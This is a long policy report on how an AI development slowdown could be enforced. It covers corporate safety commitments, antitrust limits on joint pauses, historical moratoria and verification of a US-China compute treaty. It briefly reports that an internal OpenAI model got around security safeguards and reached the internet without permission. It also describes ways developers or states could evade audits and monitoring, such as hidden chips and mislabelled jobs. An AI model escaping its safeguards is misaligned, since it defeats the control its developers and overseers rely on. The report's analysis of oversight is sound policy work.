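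Outsiders discovered the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, expected to show that diesel cars were cleaner in the United States than in Europe. In 2013, researchers it had hired at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens' emissions were roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly met it. The Volkswagens had passed when California regulators tested them in a laboratory.

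The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, which barely helped. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three crimes and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. These penalties, along with refunds, repairs and other settlements, cost it more than €30 billion worldwide.

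American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison over the company's emissions fraud, one for 40 months and the other for seven years. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Personal liability under an American AI law would be similarly difficult to enforce against an executive who stayed abroad.

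A large maximum fine did not deter Volkswagen. The law allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars regulators first named. The people responsible presumably thought detection was very unlikely, and they had reason to, because the official test was predictable and regulators rarely checked how cars behaved outside it.

An AI developer could prepare for a predictable audit in the same way, by moving experiments off the chips that auditors would inspect or by giving research jobs misleading names. Auditors should therefore choose times and samples that the company cannot predict. After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told every carmaker that it would add unpredictable tests. It later accused Fiat Chrysler and Daimler of cheating too, and both paid large settlements, so catching one company led to stricter treatment of its competitors.

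Frontier AI would be harder for outsiders to check than car emissions. The researchers in West Virginia could legally obtain a car and measure its exhaust without Volkswagen's permission, but nobody can do the same with a developer's research cluster, so access for auditors and protection for employees matter more. Speed also matters more. Volkswagen took 16 months to confess after the researchers published their findings, and a delay that long would outlast the year or so that an American slowdown is likely to gain.

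### Whether regulators have the staff

The agencies would need people who understand how frontier developers train models and use their chips. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation. The state has to compete with the companies for the same experts. For example, one contributor to their report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

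A shortage of experts can make enforcement unequal even when officials are impartial. In 2019 Charles Rettig, commissioner of the IRS, the US tax agency, explained to Congress why it audited so many low-income workers who had claimed a tax credit. He said junior staff could handle these cases quickly by post, while audits of wealthy taxpayers needed experienced examiners, and the agency had too few of them. An understaffed AI regulator might likewise pursue a small laboratory with simple records and avoid a large company with dozens of data centres and many lawyers.

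SB 27 would make this easier to avoid because it would cover only about five companies. The state could inspect all of them on the same minimum schedule and add surprise visits, with larger teams for companies that use more chips. This would require reliable funding, and Focal News reports that the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided. Charging fees in proportion to each company's compute would let the budget grow with the work. The state should collect the fees and pay the evaluators itself, as Gujarat did, so that no company becomes its evaluator's client.

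## Whether large AI companies keep safety rules and promises

A slowdown would need fewer inspectors if most developers obeyed it willingly. Large AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, so outsiders can check how well the companies keep them.

### Scores against the 2023 and 2024 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies agreed, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications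 up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, while the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

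A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a commitment. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences against thieves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some signatories also developed few models of their own, so they had little to protect. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, outsiders often could not tell whether they had kept their promises, which is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, fitted to each kind of company, with a public report after six months.

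The commitments that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 come closer to a slowdown. Signatories promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. This failure is clear because anyone can check whether a framework has been published, and meeting the deadline would have taken little effort.

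The frameworks that did appear commit companies to less than the Seoul promise suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%. These scores rate what the companies wrote, not whether they followed it, so a company with a weak framework might follow it perfectly. But the paper also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them.

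*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies translate vague safety commitments into specific controls before a review. For example, a company that promises strong security might list the employees who can copy a model's weights, and a reviewer could check that list against the access records. An R&D compute cap would avoid much of this vagueness because it is a number, but the company and the reviewer could still disagree about what counts as research.

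### Broken promises and rewritten ones

The closest precedent for a rule on how companies divide their compute is discouraging. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had already secured to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible never received close to that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The public learned of the shortfall from people who knew the team's work, and no auditor could have noticed it earlier.

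Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer that violates its own published safety framework also violates the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required additional safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had complied with the law.

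SB 53 lets a company change its safety framework. The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change, and from then on it has to follow only the new version. Some frameworks already include conditions for changing their requirements. Since April 2025, OpenAI's has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

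Companies can decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the AI Act, but they can show that they comply in other ways.

A company that breaks a safety promise can face embarrassment or a lawsuit. If it lawfully rewrites the promise first, a regulator has nothing to punish, though the risk to the public is the same. Legislators who want a slowdown to last would therefore have to put the limit in the statute, as SB 27 would do with its compute cap, rather than let each developer set a limit in its own framework.

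### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic is a useful test case because it asks for limits on frontier AI and would be among the first companies to face them. In September 2023 it published a policy that committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not caught up, regardless of what other companies did.

The company removed this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic made the change openly, and its policy had always allowed for revisions, so it revised its promise rather than breaking it. However, a commitment to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing,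 and Anthropic withdrew the commitment because it expected to lose more than before.

In a June essay, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it expected the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Such an agreement would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries and specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The institute argued that a company that stopped alone would only change who was in the lead.

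That argument reasonably describes a race, but the condition is very hard to meet. If it includes Chinese laboratories, Anthropic's American competitors cannot satisfy it on their own, and until a verification system exists, the statement does not commit the company to anything. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that the call did not seem genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

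In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Requiring every developer to adopt testing that Anthropic already does, for example, would cost its rivals more.

Amodei argues that competition spreads good practice. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies usually then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company. Competition for employees could plausibly spread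 a testing method, which helps a company recruit with little sacrifice. It is less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that paused would have fewer customers and might attract fewer applicants.

### What the November delay cost

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

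Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's forecasting model estimates that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different delays. Anthropic's next model might arrive roughly six weeks later, which matters to its customers even if the field as a whole loses much less time.

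By the same measure, Anthropic's 14-day deployment lag has a larger effect. Lifland expects it to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if it applies throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. An error in the model would affect both estimates, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

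Outsiders cannot easily tell how much work the delay displaced. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception. A third pointed to the company's other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The embedded evaluators from METR could partly settle the question if Anthropic let them publish when it had planned to start the run and how it used its chips instead.

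The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic went public in an offering that raised $81 billion. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do great harm, though prices move for many reasons. As a public company, Anthropic also has a new reason to be truthful, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements about its business.

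OpenAI delayed a model in 2026 before Anthropic did. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position. Their delays suggest that a leading developer will give up some weeks without a legal order, but neither company has shown that it would give up a year, which is roughly the goal of the more ambitious American proposals.

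### The White House Accord

The federal government has responded to these concerns mainly with another set of voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest investors in AI, did not sign.

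*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that the companies accepted. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor would then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI.

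The original two-page text gave no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date.

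No company faces a penalty for missing a deadline. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover.

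The accord corrects some weaknesses of the 2023 commitments. Its deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, and the auditor may find failures that researchers reading company websites would miss. But none of the published deadlines requires a company to release its auditor's findings. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta or Nvidia, which both signed the accord, had kept their earlier promise on weight security. Unless the new auditors' findings become public, a later study of the accord could also lack evidence of whether companies kept their promises.

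A voluntary promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would risk FTC action. A signatory that openly missed the deadline or withdrew from the accord probably would not.

### Why a joint pause may break antitrust law

Anthropic says it would pause if its competitors did. The obvious way to arrange that is a contract between the companies, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could place a joint pause in this category,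 since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

The companies' legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause some of their work when a model fails. Other developers would be told of the failure and pause related research until the first developer had found adequate precautions. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, a court would have no agreement to condemn. A formal contract between the companies would carry the greatest risk. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict its rivals' output.

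A pause would be more reliable if companies notified their competitors, verified that those competitors had stopped and penalised any that had not. But these steps would also give a plaintiff good evidence that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Arguing that the pause made the public safer might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could reply that their case involves catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. They might win, but only after years of litigation, and a company that lost could owe three times the damage its opponents had suffered.

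Courts and prosecutors have reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The companies presented their agreement to share technology as cooperation on a public problem, but the government said it removed each company's incentive to introduce a device before the others. The defendants settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could likewise use a safety pause to protect existing products from newer ones, or to hold back a smaller rival that was catching up.

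Felstead suggests two ways to protect companies from antitrust claims. First, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. They had already opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Such an explanation would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Second, Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. A state law such as SB 27 would help for the same reason, because each company would answer to California and would not need an agreement with the others. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long protected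 joint petitions to government from antitrust claims.

AI companies might also be able to agree to slow down under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Congress designed this power to help companies produce more of what the country needs for its defence, so an agreement to produce less would be a strange use of it.

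The Trump administration has shown little interest in helping. David Sacks rejected an antitrust waiver for the AI companies, saying that any of them could slow down without one. That is legally correct for a company acting alone, but it does not answer the companies' argument that acting alone would achieve little. It does make it harder for them to blame the law when they choose not to delay, since Anthropic and OpenAI needed no waiver for their own delays.

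### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once agreed to pause part of their field. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

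No one is known to have violated the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions graded by risk, which allowed most experiments to resume but still barred the most dangerous ones.

Felstead recalls a similar appeal in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no laboratory paused. Musk was among the signers, and a few months later he announced a new AI company, xAI.

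AI shares some of the conditions that helped the biologists. Only a few organisations can do the most advanced work, and several of their leaders have warned of its dangers. But Berg's group was asking others to postpone experiments that its own members had already given up or were ready to postpone. The ban also covered only two narrow categories of experiment, so laboratories could continue most of their research, and everyone expected a conference within months to reconsider it.

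Biologists in 1974 also had different incentives from AI companies. They competed mainly for scientific credit, which they could get only by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI company can secretly use a forbidden training method and earn money from the resulting model. It also has to keep paying staff, data centre costs and investors during a pause.

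The later history of the DNA rules is a better guide to what happens once companies have a stake. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. NIH could enforce them only by withdrawing grants, so the guidelines did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have bound everyone, but none passed. Companies generally said they would follow the guidelines anyway, partly because an accident could have led to lawsuits and stricter laws. NIH later let them register projects voluntarily and protected their trade secrets.

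Some scientists bound by the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA broke them. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one, and the public learned of the breach only when *Science* reported it that September. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and NIH withdrew some of his funding. In both cases, ambitious researchers in a race broke rules that carried real penalties.

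The guidelines also affected who won such races. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a laboratory of the highest security level because it was using natural human DNA. The team travelled to a British military research site that had one, but the experiment failed when rat DNA contaminated the samples. The young company Genentech and its academic partners built the gene from chemicals instead, which exempted them from the strictest precautions, and they announced success that September. Genentech's approach was arguably safer as well as faster, so there was good reason to treat it differently, but the case shows how much an exemption can help when competitors are close together.

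In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance requiring everyone doing recombinant DNA research there, including private companies, to follow the NIH guidelines. Businesses did not avoid the city as a result. Biogen opened laboratories there in 1982, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. However, the ordinance required safer laboratories and did not limit how much research a company could do, so complying with it cost companies far less than complying with SB 27's compute cap would.

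## How rival states could verify a slowdown

Inside one country, a regulator can demand a company's records and take the company to court. The United States and China have no such power over each other, so each would want proof that the other was slowing down before holding back its own developers. That proof would have to come from verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

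In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, including the checks needed to verify compliance. They concede that no government is yet willing to sign it. The draft's limits are so low that inspectors would have to catch much smaller violations than under most other slowdown proposals.

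### Three training runs under the draft treaty

The draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The training times below use the draft's assumption that the chips run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision format.

A university group can train a small model with 10^21 FLOP in about a day and a half on eight H100s. Because the run is below 10^22 FLOP, the group can start without telling anyone, and it can keep its chips in its own building.

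A company that wants to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP must first report the run and give inspectors access to its code and training data. One American and one Chinese inspector must then confirm that the code uses only techniques on an approved list and approve the run in writing. An international technical body can take copies of the model during training and order a pause. Either government could therefore block a medium-sized project in the other's territory.

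The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not use 3×10^24, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 took. The technical body could grant a waiver for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but the United States or China could veto it.

Models that exist before the treaty takes effect are exempt from the ban, though their owners may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They have released many of these for anyone to download, so governments could not withdraw them.

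The draft also requires developers to count either the equivalent number of operations in a standard 16-bit format or the total number they actually perform, whichever is higher. California's SB 27, by contrast, would let companies choose a measure that favors them.

A separate hardware limit bars anyone from keeping a cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster that size takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which makes a banned run very slow. But it would reach 10^23 in only 73 days, so the company with the translation model could skip the approval process and train on 16 chips of its own. Inspectors would probably learn of it only from an informant.

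### Finding the chips that already exist

Governments would first have to find the chips that companies, universities and state bodies already own. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared site if necessary. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

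An appendix to the draft has a slower schedule, which starts with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
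| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each listed size would need for a banned run, but some clusters of sizes in between could finish one before their deadline. For example, a cluster of 9,000 chips could stay hidden until day 10 but would need only 31 hours to reach 10^24. The appendix also allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although the treaty text requires this within 120 days.

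Large AI data centres are easy to find. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the buildings, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate these sites. They would also have inspectors visit aluminium smelters and other heavy electricity users in case someone had converted them into data centres. Satellites are much less useful for clusters of 1,000 chips and of no use for clusters of 100. To find these smaller clusters, governments would rely on mandatory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Governments could also pay owners to come forward.

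Scher and colleagues argue against monitoring only new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Existing chips will soon be a small part of the world's computing power, since the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. But ten thousand hidden H100s can complete the same training run whether they make up 1% of the world's compute or 0.1%.

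### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

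China's own chip industry complicates this because it is growing and lies outside the Western supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. The draft would let members trade chips fairly freely but would require the United States and China to agree to each sale of chipmaking equipment. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, but a country that built a factory and then left the treaty could keep making them for much longer.

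### How well chip controls hold against smugglers

American export controls already restrict who may have advanced AI chips, and determined buyers in China have got around them on a large scale.

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. At the median, these chips supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

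Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates cover different periods and use different units, so they do not show how fast smuggling grew. Both also depend on known cases, so misjudging how many cases stay hidden could distort them.

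Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a gap can have innocent causes, like goods that only pass through a port, but it is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

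Prosecutors have started to charge senior people in the industry. On 8 December 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). One is Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. The alleged buyers included the Singapore company Megaspeed and customers with ties to China's armed forces. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the defendants allegedly deceived American inspectors after the chips had left for China. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the charges are unproven.

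The charges matter for the draft treaty because Super Micro is one of the server makers whose sales records inspectors would use to find existing chips. Even an honest manufacturer may know little about where its products end up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the indictment does not accuse, told the Senate that chips probably leaked from the company's "customer's customer's customer". Occasional visits also seem to offer weak protection. The draft's register of serial numbers, together with permanent cameras, should make deception harder.

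By Epoch AI's median estimate, 1% of the smuggled chips would be 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under two days. A treaty might still do better than export controls. China's government has little reason to enforce American rules, but as a member it would have promised to register every cluster in the country, wherever its chips came from. Buyers of smuggled chips might come forward if the treaty let them keep the chips and use them under supervision. But if China's government wanted to cheat, smuggled chips would be the most useful ones to leave unregistered, because they would be missing from any honest sales record.

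### Inspecting data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are being used for. The draft calls for permanent monitoring at each declared site, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare the jobs they run, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results match. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

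*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into parts. A verifier must confirm that the declared jobs took place and obeyed the rules, and must rule out both undeclared jobs at known sites and the existence of unknown sites. A cheating government will choose whichever part has the weakest checks, so excellent cameras in declared data centres add little if it can easily hide another data centre.

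The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security. Many intelligence agencies and armed forces own more than 16 H100s' worth of chips for work unrelated to AI, and their governments would refuse to sign if foreigners could examine everything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members may see this arrangement as unfair. It would also create a partial exemption that a government planning to cheat would want.

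### Telling training from serving

The treaty would let companies keep serving existing models to customers, so inspectors would need to distinguish serving from training, which can run on the same chips.

One method limits how fast groups of chips can communicate with the outside. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that serve a model to users mostly send out text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text but not the updates. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment and would not reveal a company's code.

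The method would be better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing the draft's limit, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. Inspectors would have to use smaller groups or combine the method with others. Researchers are also learning to train models across distant sites with less communication, which would make the method less effective.

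Inspectors could instead account for the time of every chip. An operator would show that its declared jobs used nearly all of that time, leaving too little for a banned run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 15,000 remain, enough for a banned run of 10^24 FLOP every month, since each run needs about 11,700. To rule out such a run at a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to leave less than 0.4% of chip time unexplained. Current methods of inferring a chip's work from outside, for instance from its power use, are not nearly that precise when the operator is trying to mislead.

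Inspectors may need to monitor the use of AI models as well as their training. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. AI now does part of that research, so a company could obey every limit on training while using its existing models to search for better algorithms. Inspectors would then need software that examines what users ask and what the models answer. Many companies already use such software to block misuse, but it would be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the software covers every chip.

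### Interviews, informants and surprise inspections

A state that broke the treaty on a large scale would have to rely on many people who could inform on it, as would a company hiding research. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those counts don't include everyone who built and maintained the data centres.

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had done restricted work or were working on something close to it. They could also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could attend the interview to prevent abuse, but its presence would make it dangerous for the researcher to reveal that government's cheating. Better lie detection would help, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists research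 on it as a possible measure. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it.

Whistleblowers would need protection from states as well as employers. The draft would cancel any contract that forbids a disclosure and ban retaliation against informants and their families. Members would also have to offer them asylum. Rewards could encourage more disclosures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A government might see similar payments from abroad as bribes to betray it. It could also limit a secret project to a few loyal people, which will become easier as AI does more of the work.

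Members that received credible information could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such visits a year. However, the treaty's governing council must unanimously approve each inspection, and at first the council consists only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious flaw in a treaty intended mainly to reassure these two governments about each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

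### Which checks are ready now

Baker and colleagues group the checks into six "layers", each meant to provide evidence of compliance on its own. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These could start with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined state. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A capable state could probably defeat these until engineers had developed and tested them much further.

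Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of work. One of the more promising is adding a secure processor to existing chips to record or restrict their activity. They thought a version could be ready to install in under two years. Governments that could not wait would have to allow more intrusive inspections instead.

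Progress since then has been slow. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that chip features that could resist a capable state were still two to five years away. In June 2026, Scher still listed chip monitoring among the methods that need significant research.

The "six layers" are also designed for much larger violations than the smallest ones the draft treaty would ban, since Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, 15 times the draft's limit. Their methods would therefore suit an agreement that restricts only the largest training runs better than one that covers as few as 16 chips. An agreement limited to the largest runs would be easier to verify, but it would delay dangerous AI for less time as algorithms improved.

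### Why research is harder to verify than chips

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch will shrink just as fast. If a treaty can safely ignore clusters of up to 16 H100s today, that limit would fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years it would be less than one, and inspectors would have to monitor powerful home computers. A single discovery can have a similar effect without warning. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would lower the limit from 16 chips to about two.

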